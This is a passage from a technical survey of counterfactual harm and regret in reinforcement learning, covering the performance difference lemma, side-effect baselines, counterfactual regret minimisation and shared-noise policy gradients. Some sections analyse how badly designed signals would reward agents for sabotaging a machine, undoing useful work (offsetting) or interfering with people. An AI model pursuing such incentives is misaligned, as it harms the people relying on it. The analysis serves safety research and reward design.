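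Their own counterexamples are cases where the causal definition counts too much as harm. In one, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will kill him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so under the definition the officer harmed the soldier, even though he could not have saved him. Lowering the default utility far enough to excuse the officer would also excuse the sharpshooter who killed the soldier.

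Using a default utility d can also cause a harm to be missed. Suppose Bob has 1 dollar when Alice steals some money from his account, and Eve replaces it. If the default is having 1 dollar, Bob is no worse off than the default, so Alice's theft counts as harmless. To count the theft in full, d would have to rise with the amount she stole.

These examples appeal to intuition, and in many of them a different default or a different set of paths gives the answer people want. A court can argue about such choices after the event, but the designers of a learning agent have to make them before training, for situations they may not have imagined.

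### What a learner could compute

A learner with a causal model can easily estimate counterfactual harm. It draws a value of ε, computes the person's utility under the action and under the default, sets any gain to zero, and averages over many draws. This works for continuous actions and outcomes, such as drug doses and symptom scores. To estimate direct harm, the learner must also feed the actual values of some variables into the mechanisms.

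For some models there is an exact formula. Suppose the outcome is μ(a) + σ(a)ε, where ε has a standard normal distribution, and utility equals the outcome. Let ΔU be the action's expected utility minus the default's, let Δσ be the difference between their values of σ, and let z = ΔU/|Δσ|. Richens and colleagues derive a result that can be written as

E[h(a)] = |Δσ| φ(z) − ΔU Φ(−z)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the cumulative probability. Consider an investment whose return has a mean and a standard deviation of 100 dollars. Doubling it adds 100 dollars to the expected return and causes an expected harm of about 8.33 dollars, which comes from the 16% of cases where the investment loses money. The formula assumes that the same ε determines the outcome under both actions. That is reasonable for an investor too small to move the market, but for two doses of a drug it is an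 assumption about patients that a trial cannot confirm.

The causal definition is much harder to compute because the learner has to consider every alternative action and every set of variables that it might hold fixed. With 20 such variables, there are about a million sets for each alternative, and a continuous range of doses gives infinitely many alternatives. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action caused harm is DP-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably has no efficient general solution. They expect most practical models to be small enough for an exhaustive search. The problem also becomes tractable if no variables are held fixed, but then Alice's theft again doesn't count as harm to Bob.

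## Regret over a sequence of actions

A surgeon's incision injures the patient, and the benefit comes only later, if he removes the tumour and closes the wound. To measure the incision's harm, we have to make assumptions about what he does next and what he would have done next if he had not cut. The formulas for a single decision avoid this problem because no further actions follow. Richens and colleagues also define harm for single actions, but note that their definition could extend to sequences.

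### One step or a whole episode

Let π be the agent's policy and π₀ the reference policy, which gives a default action for every state. Let ε now stand for the exogenous noise of every step in an episode, and G(π, ε) for the return from following π throughout. The trajectory is the resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards, and its signed regret is

G(π₀, ε) − G(π, ε)

Trajectory regret requires no assumptions about later actions, because each policy runs from beginning to end. But it gives only one number for the entire episode. If an operation with two hundred steps went badly, we would know how much the patient lost, but not which step was to blame.

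Regret for a single step starts from the state the agent is actually in, and compares its action with the default action there. There are several ways to treat what happens afterwards:

- **Immediate comparison** ignores it and compares only the two rewards at this step.
- **Reference continuation** assumes that the agent follows π₀ from the next step on, whichever action it takes now.
- **Agent continuation** assumes that the agent follows its own policy π from the next step on.

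Suppose the surgeon's default is to do nothing. An immediate comparison counts only the wound. Under reference continuation, the surgeon cuts and then walks away, so the patient may bleed to death. Under agent continuation, he completes the operation, and the regret is negative if the operation helps the patient.

### The performance difference lemma

Reference continuation sounds the least realistic, since the surgeon has no intention of walking away. Yet the regrets it produces add up to the right total. Let V₀(s) be the expected return from following π₀ from state s, and let Q₀(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a first and following π₀ afterwards. The expected signed regret of the action is V₀(s) − Q₀(s, a). With the sign reversed, this is the action's advantage over the reference policy:

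A₀(s, a) = Q₀(s, a) − V₀(s)

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the advantages of the agent's actions sum to the difference in return between the two policies, a result known as the performance difference lemma. Let J(π) be the expected return of π from the start of the episode. The proof has three steps.

1. By definition, Q₀(Sₜ, Aₜ) is the expected value of Rₜ + γV₀(Sₜ₊₁). The expected advantage at step t is therefore the expected value of Rₜ + γV₀(Sₜ₊₁) − V₀(Sₜ).
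2. Multiply the advantage at step t by γᵗ⁻¹ and add up all the steps. The term γV₀(S₂) appears with a plus sign at step 1 and with a minus sign at step 2, so it cancels. The same happens for every later state.
3. Only the discounted rewards and −V₀(S₁) remain. The rewards average J(π) and V₀(S₁) averages J(π₀).

Hence, if the agent follows π,

E[A₀(S₁, A₁) + γA₀(S₂, A₂) + γ²A₀(S₃, A₃) + …] = J(π) − J(π₀)

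If the episode never ends, stopping the sum at any step leaves one extra term, which *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) writes out. This term contains a power of γ that shrinks towards zero, so it vanishes in the limit as long as the rewards are bounded. Kakade and Langford's formula has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) because they rescale values to the size of a single reward and average over steps instead of adding them up. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) credits them with one of the first statements of the lemma and notes that versions for fixed-length episodes are now common.

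With the signs reversed, the expected sum of signed regrets is J(π₀) − J(π). The agent cannot change J(π₀), so minimising this sum is the same as maximising expected return. The equivalence for single decisions therefore also holds for sequences of any length, even though the default action at each step depends on the state the agent has reached.

The reference policy can be a bad one. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, use the lemma to show that replacing the rewards with the advantages over any policy leaves the best policy unchanged. They are interested in language models that receive a reward only for a final answer, where developers want a score for each reasoning step. When the advantages are estimates, the guarantee weakens as episodes grow longer, because errors can accumulate across steps.

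Subtracting V₀ is essential. Suppose one option gives a reward of 6 now and nothing later, and another gives nothing now and 5 later, with no further choice to make. If we use the action values themselves as rewards, the first option scores 6 + 0 and the second scores 5 + 5, because the later reward is counted twice. Jia and colleagues construct a case in which an agent trained on raw action values loses at least a third of the largest possible return.

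The lemma is about averages, but *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) states a version that fixes the sequence of disturbances to a controlled system and averages only over the remaining randomness. In an SCM, fixing the noise removes all randomness, so the sum is exact for every episode. Suppose a patient survives an operation and would also have lived without it. Cutting her and walking away would have killed her, so the incision has a signed regret of one life. Closing the wound has a signed regret of minus one life, because walking away at that point would have killed her. The total is correctly zero, since she lives with or without the operation.

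### Comparing only immediate rewards

The sum is wrong if we leave out the continuation. For example, an agent looks after a machine for two steps, without discounting. At step 1 it can maintain the machine or sabotage it, and both give a reward of 0. At step 2 it can take the default action of letting the machine run, or an active option that works around any damage.

| First action | Default at step 2 | Active option at step 2 |
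|---|---|---|
| Keep | 10 | 10 |
| Sabotage | 0 | 8 |

The reference policy keeps the machine in order and then lets it run, for a return of 10. An agent that sabotages the machine and then takes the active option gets 8, so its score (signed regret with the sign reversed) relative to the reference should be −2. Here are its scores under different comparisons.

| Comparison | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
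|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rewards, default taken from the agent's current state | 0 | +8 | +8 |
| Reference continuation | −10 | +8 | −2 |
| Agent continuation | −2 | +8 | +6 |
| Immediate rewards, default followed since the start | 0 | −2 | −2 |

An immediate comparison in the agent's current state gives sabotage a score of +8 and keeping the machine in order a score of 0, so a learner trained on this signal would sabotage the machine. The default yields 0 at step 2 only because of the agent's action at step 1, so the agent gets credit for making up most of a loss that it caused.

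Reference continuation removes this incentive because it penalizes the agent for making the default worse. If the agent sabotages the machine and then follows the default, it gets 0 instead of 10, so sabotage scores −10 at step 1. The agent then scores 8 at step 2, for a total of −2. The comparison in the last row also works, because it compares the agent's rewards with those from an undamaged machine, and the differences at each step always sum to the difference in return. An immediate comparison therefore fails only when the agent can influence the state from which the default starts.

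The same omission hides delayed harm. If the agent sabotages the machine and then lets it run, its immediate scores are both 0, although it has lost the full 10. Counting only losses would not help, since neither step shows one. Likewise, if a drug slowly damages a patient's liver and the damage appears years later, every option the doctor has at that visit involves the same damaged liver, so comparing those options would not identify the prescription as the cause.

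Agent continuation is wrong in a less obvious way. It does penalise sabotage at step 1, because the agent's own policy would earn 10 after keeping the machine in order and only 8 after sabotaging it. But the +8 at step 2 compares the active option with a default action that would be disastrous in a sabotaged machine, so the total is +6, as if the agent were doing better than the reference. This total does describe the effect of a small change in policy. If the agent replaced each of its actions with the default with probability α, its return would be 10α + 8(1 − α)², which falls by about 6α for small α. Yet for α above 0.75 the return exceeds 8, and at α = 1 it is 10. Kakade and Langford point out that, in general, the effect of a small policy change depends on the states the current policy visits, whereas the full difference between two policies depends on the states the new one would visit.

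### Which gains may offset which losses

Signed regret gives the same total whether we calculate it for each step or for the whole trajectory, but one-sided regret does not. With reference continuation, the signed regrets of sabotage and the active option are 10 and −8. Setting negative values to zero at each step gives a total of 10, while adding the regrets first gives 2.

Truncating at every step would make surgery seem extremely harmful. The incision would count as a death, because the reference continuation leaves the patient bleeding, and closing the wound would not offset it. An agent with any substantial harm aversion would never operate, even when operating is completely safe. Treating the operation as a single action would avoid this, but then someone has to decide where one action ends and the next begins.

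Truncating only at the end of the trajectory fits the counterfactual comparative account better, since on that account harm depends on whether a person is worse off on balance. But it can miss serious harms when earlier benefits offset them. Suppose a surgeon saves a patient who would have died within a week, and a month later gives her a careless prescription that kills her. She is no worse off than if the surgeon had never treated her, so the one-sided regret of the whole trajectory is zero. Yet most people would say that the prescription harmed her. To count that harm, the reference must start from the patient's state after the surgeon saved her.

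### Fixed and moving references

The question is therefore whether to run the default from the start of the episode or restart it from the agent's current state. Research on side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase while crossing a room, has examined this choice closely. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step. The penalty is β times a measure of how far the current state departs from a reference state, called the baseline.

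Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state, compared with the baseline. Like one-sided regret, it counts gains as zero. Turner and colleagues proposed a related measure, attainable utility, which tracks how much the agent's ability to pursue a range of goals changes in either direction. Neither measure refers to anyone's welfare. The idea is that destroying options is usually bad, even if the designer has not said which ones matter.

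The choice of baseline is separate from the choice of measure, and each baseline has its own fault.

| Baseline | Reference state | Example of what can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state at the beginning | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it |
| Inaction | The state if the agent had done nothing since the beginning | The agent takes a vase off a belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back to break |
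| Stepwise inaction | The state if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action | The agent puts a vase on a belt, and the penalty misses the later breakage |

With the starting state as baseline, the agent is penalised for changes that other people make, which gives it a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. Running the default from the start to get the baseline removes the problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it can give the agent an incentive to undo its own useful work. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalised for as long as the rescued vase stays intact, and it can end the penalty by breaking the vase. This behaviour, called offsetting, occurs only if the measure penalises the rescue. One-sided regret in the owner's utility would not penalise the rescue, because she gains from it.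 But it would not penalise breaking the vase afterwards either, which is the same gap as in the case of the careless prescription.

Stepwise inaction prevents offsetting because each action counts once, at the time the agent takes it. But in its simple form, it misses delayed effects. When the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also includes the broken vase. Inaction rollouts fix this by simulating what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on. The agent runs one rollout from its current state and another from the baseline, and compares them. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later time, whereas Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later time, with a discount. In small grid worlds, agents with this baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility avoided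 both interference and offsetting.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, show that inaction rollouts, another form of reference continuation, do not solve the problem of delayed harm. In their example, an agent must open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The rollouts correctly penalize the agent for the vase when it opens the door. But once the agent is outside, the default outcome already includes the broken vase. Leaving the door open adds no further penalty, so the agent has no incentive to close it.

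Signed regret would provide that incentive. If the vase is worth 1, opening the door has a regret of 1 and closing it has a regret of −1, because the vase would otherwise break. An agent that closes the door has a total regret of 0, and one that leaves it open has a total of 1. Setting negative values to zero removes the reward for closing the door, so both agents have a total of 1. A measure that counts changes in both directions is even worse, because it penalizes saving the vase as another departure from the default. The problem therefore comes from combining a moving reference with a penalty that gives no credit for repairs. The performance difference lemma also uses a moving reference, but it holds only if gains are counted as well as losses.

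Krakovna and colleagues recommend running the default from the start of the episode, where the vase is intact, so that the agent has a reason to close the door. Their method rewards the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. This reward alone would encourage interference, because an agent that might need some food later would have a reason to take it from a person about to eat it. They therefore simulate a second agent that starts each future task from the state the default would have produced, and reward the first agent only for tasks that both agents can complete.

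They also define an auxiliary reward as creating an incentive to interfere if, with no task reward, some policy earns more of it than the default policy does. They prove that their method creates no such incentive in deterministic environments. Penalizing one-sided regret doesn't create one either, because the default has zero regret against itself and no policy can have less. Penalizing signed regret does create one whenever some policy has a higher return than the default.

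Fixing the default at the start catches delayed harm and encourages repair, but lets an agent take back benefits it has given. If the default instead moves with the agent, it protects people the agent has already helped but may not count damage already done. For the surgeon, the fixed default is never to operate, and the moving default is to put down the scalpel now, perhaps with the wound still open. A fixed default also requires the agent to simulate an increasingly long alternative history as the episode goes on. Krakovna and colleagues add that in some environments it is unclear what doing nothing would mean. On a motorway, for example, releasing a car's controls is itself dangerous.

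### Policy regret

In most of reinforcement learning theory, "regret" refers to policy regret, the expected shortfall of a policy against the best policy. Theorists usually total it over the course of learning. For example, *Narrowing the Gap between Adversarial and Stochastic MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) sums, over all episodes, the expected return of a fixed policy minus that of the policy the agent used in that episode. The total measures how much expected return the agent loses while it learns. A good algorithm makes this total grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero.

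Policy regret is the trajectory regret averaged over the noise, with the best policy as the reference. Averaging removes the information about how individual episodes would have gone under the reference policy. In the earlier medical example, both treatments have zero policy regret against the best choice a doctor can make without further tests. An algorithm that guarantees low policy regret may therefore settle on either, even though only treatment 2 kills patients who would have lived untreated.

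### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation has a misleading name. Zinkevich and colleagues introduced it in 2007 as an algorithm for games with hidden information, such as poker. Aldridge describes it as a multi-agent method that uses repeated self-play to approach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone.

The algorithm calculates a regret for every action at every decision point, where a decision point includes everything the player can see but not the other players' cards. The counterfactual regret of action a is the product of two quantities:

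- the probability that chance and the other players' strategies would lead to this point if the player herself did everything she could to reach it
- her expected payoff from a at this point, minus her expected payoff from her current strategy there, averaged over the cards the others might hold

Suppose a poker player calls an early bet only one time in ten. If she always called, the cards and her opponent's play would bring her to a certain later decision in 30% of hands. At that decision, raising would earn her 2 chips more on average than her current strategy. The counterfactual regret for raising is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 chips, even though she reaches the decision in only 3% of hands. Ignoring how rarely she calls lets the algorithm improve her play in situations she usually avoids.

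The regret is counterfactual only in this sense. The algorithm computes averages from the rules of the game and the players' strategies, so these averages belong to the level of intervention. It does not take a hand that somebody played, infer the hidden cards from the result and replay the hand with another action.

The algorithm adds up these regrets over many rounds and plays each action in proportion to its total, treating negative totals as zero. This resembles one-sided regret, but the algorithm discards negative totals only after gains and losses from different rounds have offset each other. The algorithm also has no default that represents leaving someone alone, and the payoffs are the player's own.

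*Hindsight Rational Learning for Sequential Decision-Making* (Morrill, 2022) extends the algorithm to Markov decision processes that continue indefinitely, and describes experiments in which agents learn to be cautious, for instance by asking for help. Their caution comes from robust optimisation under uncertainty about the rewards, not from comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise.

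## What signed regret adds to learning

Training on signed regret can help an agent learn faster than training on reward, but it cannot make the agent more careful, because signed regret and expected return rank policies in the same order. The agent observes only individual returns, not its policy's expected return, and each individual return combines the effect of the agent's actions with luck. Subtracting the return that other actions would have earned with the same luck leaves mostly the effect of the actions.

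### Subtracting luck from the return

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, to raise the expected return. To find which direction to move θ, the agent estimates the gradient, which is how the expected return changes with each parameter. REINFORCE, which Williams introduced in 1992, estimates the gradient by multiplying the return G by the score z, the derivative with respect to θ of the logarithm of the probability of the action taken. Moving θ along the score makes that action more likely, so actions followed by high returns become more frequent.

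A high return may only be luck, so most methods subtract a baseline b from the return G and use (G − b)z, where z is the action's score. This does not bias the estimate if b does not depend on the action. An action's probability times its score is the derivative of that probability. Probabilities add up to 1, so these derivatives add up to 0, and the average score in any state is 0. The average of bz is therefore also 0.

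Suppose an agent chooses a good or a bad action with equal probability. The good action adds 1 to the return, and a coin toss adds or subtracts 10 whatever the agent does. If θ is the log-odds of the good action, the score is 0.5 for the good action and −0.5 for the bad one, and the true gradient is 0.25. Here are the gradient estimates from a single try.

| Action | Coin toss | No baseline | Baseline: average return | Baseline: average return for this toss |
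|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +10 | 5.5 | 5.25 | 0.25 |
| Good | −10 | −4.5 | −4.75 | 0.25 |
| Bad | +10 | −5 | −4.75 | 0.25 |
| Bad | −10 | 5 | 5.25 | 0.25 |

Each column of estimates averages 0.25, but without a baseline, or with the average return as the baseline, the agent needs about 1,600 tries before the gradient is twice its standard error. If the baseline includes the result of the coin toss, one try is enough. The return minus that baseline is the negative of the signed regret against the agent's own policy. The agent can use the toss even though it happens after the action, because the action does not affect the result.

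The proof does not cover one-sided regret, because the term from which one-sided regret subtracts the return depends on the action.

### Replaying episodes and predicting luck

Buesing and colleagues use shared noise in an algorithm called counterfactually guided policy search. The algorithm collects real episodes with a version of the policy that it updates only occasionally. It infers the noise in each episode from what happened, then reruns the episode with that noise under a newer version of the policy. It uses the resulting trajectories to improve the policy.

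The algorithm takes realistic circumstances from real episodes instead of having to invent them. But it also takes the SCM as an input, and few designers can write down the mechanisms of a complicated environment.

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, do not use the mechanisms. Their agent learns to extract information from the rest of the episode that helps predict the return, and uses the prediction as a baseline. They constrain this information so that it does not reveal the agent's actions. If the baseline in the coin example could depend on the action as well as the toss, it would equal the return exactly, so every estimate would be 0 and the agent would learn nothing.

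*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tests whether agents can separate skill from luck over a hundred steps. An early action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the reward depends on the agent's final action. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides the reward almost immediately, so later actions have no effect and should receive no credit. When the rewards were very noisy, a method that compared counterfactual outcomes under shared noise did better than every alternative tested.

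### REINFORCE Look Back

Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, calculate the baseline from imagined variations on a real episode. They call their estimator REINFORCE Look Back. At each step of the episode, it forms a group of m trajectories that start from the same state. One is what actually happened from that step on. The other m − 1 are counterfactual branches, in which the agent draws new actions from its policy while the noise at every step stays as it was in the real episode. The group's estimate of the gradient is

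ĝ = (1/m) Σⱼ (Gⱼ − bⱼ)zⱼ

where Gⱼ is the return of trajectory j from that step on, zⱼ is the score of its first action, and bⱼ is the average return of the other m − 1 trajectories. The full estimate adds up ĝ over all steps, multiplying the term for step t by γᵗ⁻¹.

The difference Gⱼ − bⱼ is the negative of trajectory j's average signed regret against the other trajectories. This regret uses agent continuation, because every trajectory follows the agent's own policy after the first action. The flaw in agent continuation that appeared in the sabotage example doesn't matter here, because agent continuation is correct for small changes in a policy, and a gradient describes only small changes.

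The estimator is unbiased for two reasons. First, counterfactual outcomes averaged over real episodes match the outcomes of actually taking the new actions, so the terms Gⱼzⱼ average to the true gradient. Second, the return of one trajectory is independent of the first action of another, because each trajectory draws its own actions and those actions do not influence the noise the trajectories share. Products such as G₂z₁ therefore average to 0, just as bz did.

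This proof does not require the true SCM. Kim and colleagues show that the exact counterfactuals of any SCM consistent with the MDP give an unbiased estimate if the noise at different steps is independent. Similarly, the average signed regret of treatment 2 is −0.3 no matter how allergy and robustness are related. Average one-sided regret can depend on which SCM is true, so a learner that uses it needs more causal knowledge.

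They checked this in RiverSwim, a standard test in which an agent swims along a row of six positions against a current. Swimming right moves the agent right with probability 0.35, leaves it in place with probability 0.6 and otherwise carries it back. Several SCMs give these probabilities but pair the outcomes of swimming left and right differently. With every SCM tested, the average estimate pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the true gradient. Sharing noise roughly halved the variance of the estimates near the best policy but made no consistent difference for an agent that swam in random directions.

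### When sharing noise helps

To state when sharing noise reduces the variance, Kim and colleagues divide the return into two parts. The first is the average return of the agent's policy for a given value of the noise. Its standard deviation, σ_luck, measures luck that affects every action alike. The rest of the return is the effect of the agent's particular actions. For each choice of actions, we can measure how much this effect varies with the noise, and σ_inter is the largest of these standard deviations. If the counterfactuals are exact, the estimator has a lower variance than the same formula with independent noise in each trajectory whenever

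σ_luck ≥ (1 + √(m + 4)) σ_inter

For a group of four, sharing noise is guaranteed to help when luck is at least about 3.8 times as large as the interaction, and it can also help when luck is smaller. But it can hurt when the noise determines which action is better. All four trajectories then support the same conclusion, which may be wrong, whereas independent trajectories would sample four different values of the noise. In a small test of this case without any luck, sharing noise multiplied the variance by 3.45. The two estimators had equal variance when σ_luck was 1.58 times σ_inter, as the theory predicted. When σ_luck was three times σ_inter, shared noise had 35% of the variance of independent noise.

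Their first main test is a bandit, a decision problem in which each episode consists of a single action. The agent sees a whole number c between −10 and 10 and chooses another, a, from the same range. Its reward is

σ² − (c − a − ε)² = σ² − (c − a)² + 2(c − a)ε − ε²

where the noise ε is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The best choice is a = c, which gives an average reward of 0. The term ε² is pure luck and grows with the square of σ, while the term that combines the noise with the action grows only in proportion to σ. Sharing noise should therefore help more as σ increases, and it did. With σ = 0.1 and a random policy, shared and independent noise gave the same variance. With σ = 60, independent noise gave 45 times as much. After ten million interactions at this noise level, the average reward was −25.5 with shared noise and −56.9 with independent noise.

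Kim and colleagues also reproduced the method of Mesnard and colleagues in this bandit. The method's constraint did not fully remove information about the action, and at σ = 60 the resulting bias was 8.7 times the size of the gradient.

In many environments, nobody can rerun events with the same noise. An agent then needs a counterfactual world model, which takes an observed transition and predicts what would have happened under another action. In the bandit, this prediction is simple arithmetic. If the agent chose 3 and observed a + ε = 40, choosing 5 would have given 42. An ordinary world model, which predicts outcomes without first observing one, has to learn the whole distribution of ε. After both models trained on 4,096 pairs of outcomes, the bias at σ = 60 was 0.3% of the gradient with the counterfactual model and 179% with the ordinary one.

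A second bandit rewards a group of agents for their joint performance, so for each agent, the other agents are the source of noise. With true simulation, one gradient estimate for 20 agents and groups of four trajectories required 61 interactions with the environment. For the same number of interactions, the method of Mesnard and colleagues did better than shared noise with true simulation but worse than shared noise with learned counterfactual models, which needed only one real interaction per estimate.

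### The dinosaur game

Both bandit experiments trained their models on pairs of outcomes with the same noise, which only a simulator can supply. For a more realistic test, Kim and colleagues used Chrome Dino, the Google browser game in which a running dinosaur meets cacti and birds. They modified it so that the dinosaur must jump over some obstacles, duck under others and stand still for the rest. The agent sees only images, and it receives a reward of 1 for passing an obstacle and −1 for a collision.

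They first trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image, on 150,000 recorded decisions. Given the recent images and an action, the model generates the next image. To get a counterfactual, they ran the model backwards from the image that actually followed to recover a noise pattern, then ran it forwards with the same pattern and a different action. In the new image, the obstacles mostly stayed where they were and the dinosaur moved differently.

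The figures below are averages over 15 training runs, with the standard deviation between runs. Survival is the number of decisions before the first collision.

| Branches | Source of branches | Collisions per 100 obstacles | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | True simulation | 7.31 ± 14.21 | 103.6 ± 29.0 |
| Shared noise | True simulation | 3.29 ± 0.36 | 113.9 ± 7.9 |
| Independent noise | Learned model | 7.89 ± 14.10 | 97.5 ± 28.2 |
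| Shared noise | Learned model | 3.77 ± 1.15 | 109.0 ± 18.9 |

Sharing noise more than halved the average collision rate, but the spreads suggest the typical run improved much less. A standard deviation of 14 around an average of 7 means a few runs went very badly. The figures for independent noise with true simulation would fit one run that hit 59% of obstacles and fourteen that hit about 3.6%. The two averages differ by 4.0 points, only slightly more than the difference's standard error of 3.7. The clearest benefit of shared noise here is that training failed less often.

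Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method that needs no counterfactuals, had a collision rate of 3.27 ± 0.86, about the same as shared noise with true simulation. A hundred updates took 75 minutes with the learned counterfactual model, compared with about 7 minutes in the simulator.

The learned model could have introduced bias by passing on information about the real action. Kim and colleagues found that a classifier could identify that action from the recovered noise pattern with 98% accuracy, so the pattern was far from independent of the action. But a classifier given the generated image instead did no better than one given only the image before the action and the new action. Most of the bias they measured in the gradient was too small to distinguish from zero.

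The agents avoided obstacles because collisions cost them reward, and shared noise only helped them learn this more reliably.

### Avoidable and unavoidable failures

Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, propose a counterfactual world model for robots that push and grasp objects. Suppose a robot pushes a red block to separate it from a blue one, but the blocks collide. From how they moved, the model infers lasting properties, such as mass and friction, and passing disturbances. It then predicts what other pushes would have done. Let J(a, ε) be the return of a sequence of actions a, where ε includes the lasting properties and the disturbances, and let a₀ be the sequence that the robot carried out. Its regret is

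maxₐ E[J(a, ε) − J(a₀, ε)]

averaged over the values of ε that fit what happened. The regret is never negative, because a₀ is one of the candidates. If the robot can infer ε exactly, this is its hindsight regret.

Yang and colleagues treat a failure with positive regret as the result of a bad choice of action, and a failure with zero regret as one that no action could have avoided in that situation. This distinction helps in deciding whether to look for a better plan. But positive regret does not show that the robot decided badly, since the better action may have depended on a disturbance it could not foresee.

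They use the comparison between the executed actions and the alternatives for three updates:

- **The next attempt.** The robot keeps its estimates of mass and friction, expects new disturbances, and starts from the plan that would have been best last time.
- **The proposal policy.** A policy that suggests plans learns to imitate each candidate sequence with a weight of exp(A/η). Here A is the candidate's advantage over the executed sequence in the inferred situation, and a smaller η makes the weights more unequal.
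- **The safety screen.** If a candidate would have caused a collision, the robot adds it to a screen that it applies to later decisions.

Yang and colleagues report no experimental results. They describe tests in which they would copy a simulator's state, try another action with the same random seed, and compare the outcome with the model's prediction. They also intend to measure how often the plan that was best in hindsight succeeds on a retry with a new seed.

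### Copying the action that was best in hindsight

Retrying with a new seed matters because the best action for one value of the noise may be bad on average. Suppose a robot carries a glass across a room. Going slowly always earns a reward of 5. Going fast earns 6 if nobody steps into the robot's path, which happens with probability 0.6, and −20 otherwise because the glass breaks. The robot cannot predict whether somebody will step out, but its camera records whether somebody did.

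In hindsight, going fast is best 60% of the time, but its average return is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−20) = −4.4. If the robot learned to copy whichever speed would have been best, it would go fast 60% of the time and earn an average of −0.64. If it always chose the speed that was most often best, it would earn an average of −4.4. Both rules do much worse than always going slowly because they ignore how much better one speed was than the other.

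Better counterfactual predictions would not correct this mistake. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives a simple way to make such predictions for smooth physical systems, such as a boat in a hidden current. It takes the position the boat actually reached and adds the difference an ordinary world model predicts between the results of the actual and alternative headings. In simulated tests, this method found an action that would have reached the goal in 35–69% of events, compared with 14–23% for a planner with a perfect simulator but no knowledge of the outcome. This helps explain why an attempt failed, but the boat will meet a different current next time.

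The policy gradient methods avoid the mistake because they keep the size of each difference. If the robot goes fast or slowly with equal probability, each unit of difference in return adds 0.25 to the gradient, as in the coin example. Episodes with a clear path contribute +0.25 on average, and episodes with somebody in the way contribute −6.25, where positive values favour going fast. The overall average is 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 6.25 = −2.35, so the robot learns to go slowly. This holds for REINFORCE Look Back, and for the method of Mesnard and colleagues if its baseline is independent of the action. Sharing noise does not speed up learning here, because luck and interaction have the same standard deviation, about 6.4, and with groups of four the estimates would be noisier than with independent noise.

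Counterfactually guided policy search also evaluates policies correctly, because it averages each policy's return over all the recorded episodes. Whether its improvement step gives the right answer is less certain. Kim and colleagues describe this step as regression weighted by the return, so the policy imitates trajectories with higher returns more strongly. If the weights rose exponentially with the return, the policy would favour going fast, which would get an average weight of 0.6 × e⁶ ≈ 242, over going slowly, which would get e⁵ ≈ 148.

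The proposal policy in *WhatIf* can fail in this way. Suppose the robot went slowly in every recorded episode and the model evaluates both speeds equally often. With η = 1, going slowly has a weight of 1 and going fast has an average weight of about 0.6 × e = 1.63, so the policy would propose going fast 62% of the time. With η above about 2, the policy would favour going slowly. A few recorded crashes would also correct the policy, because avoiding a crash has an advantage of 25 and so gets an enormous weight.

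A planner makes the final choice by comparing average returns under new disturbances. If its current plan is to go slowly, it will reject going fast. But the next attempt starts from the plan that was best in hindsight, which may be to go fast. Yang and colleagues also forbid the robot to change plans if the new plan would do worse than the current one in more than a fraction ε₀ of situations. Going slowly earns 1 less than going fast in 60% of situations. For any ε₀ below 0.6, the rule would therefore keep the robot going fast, which averages −4.4, unless the designers had set it to ignore losses as small as 1. The safety screen might still stop the robot, since a recorded episode with somebody in its path would show that going fast causes a collision. But a screen that excludes an action after one imagined collision could also exclude good actions that very rarely go wrong.

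If the camera did not record whether the path was clear, a robot that went slowly would not learn how going fast would have turned out. A correct counterfactual model would predict the average of −4.4 for going fast, and going slowly would remain the best plan in hindsight. The danger therefore arises when the robot can afterwards reconstruct noise that it could not predict.

### Regret early in learning

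Regret can also mislead when the imagined alternative is wrong, and there is some evidence of this in people. In *Learning From 'What Might Have Been'*, Petrova, Gross and Gerstenberg asked participants to pick fruit repeatedly from three trees, which gave ripe fruit with probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. Participants saw only the fruit they picked. Those asked about regret early in the task performed worse than those asked later or not at all. Since the later questions hurt performance less, the interruption alone probably does not explain the difference.

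Petrova and colleagues suggest that people who know little about their options imagine inaccurate alternatives and learn from them. In one of their models, each tree starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives an estimated success rate of 0.5. After a rotten fruit, the model adds a fraction w of a success to each of the other two trees. With w = 0.5, ten rotten fruits from other trees would raise the estimate for an untried tree from 0.5 to 6/7 (about 86%), even if it were the worst of the three. The trees are independent, so a correct counterfactual model would leave that estimate at 0.5.

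In another of their models, the person imagines a success or a failure for each unchosen tree according to her current estimate. This does not raise her estimates on average, but she counts her guesses as evidence, so she becomes more confident without having seen anything new.

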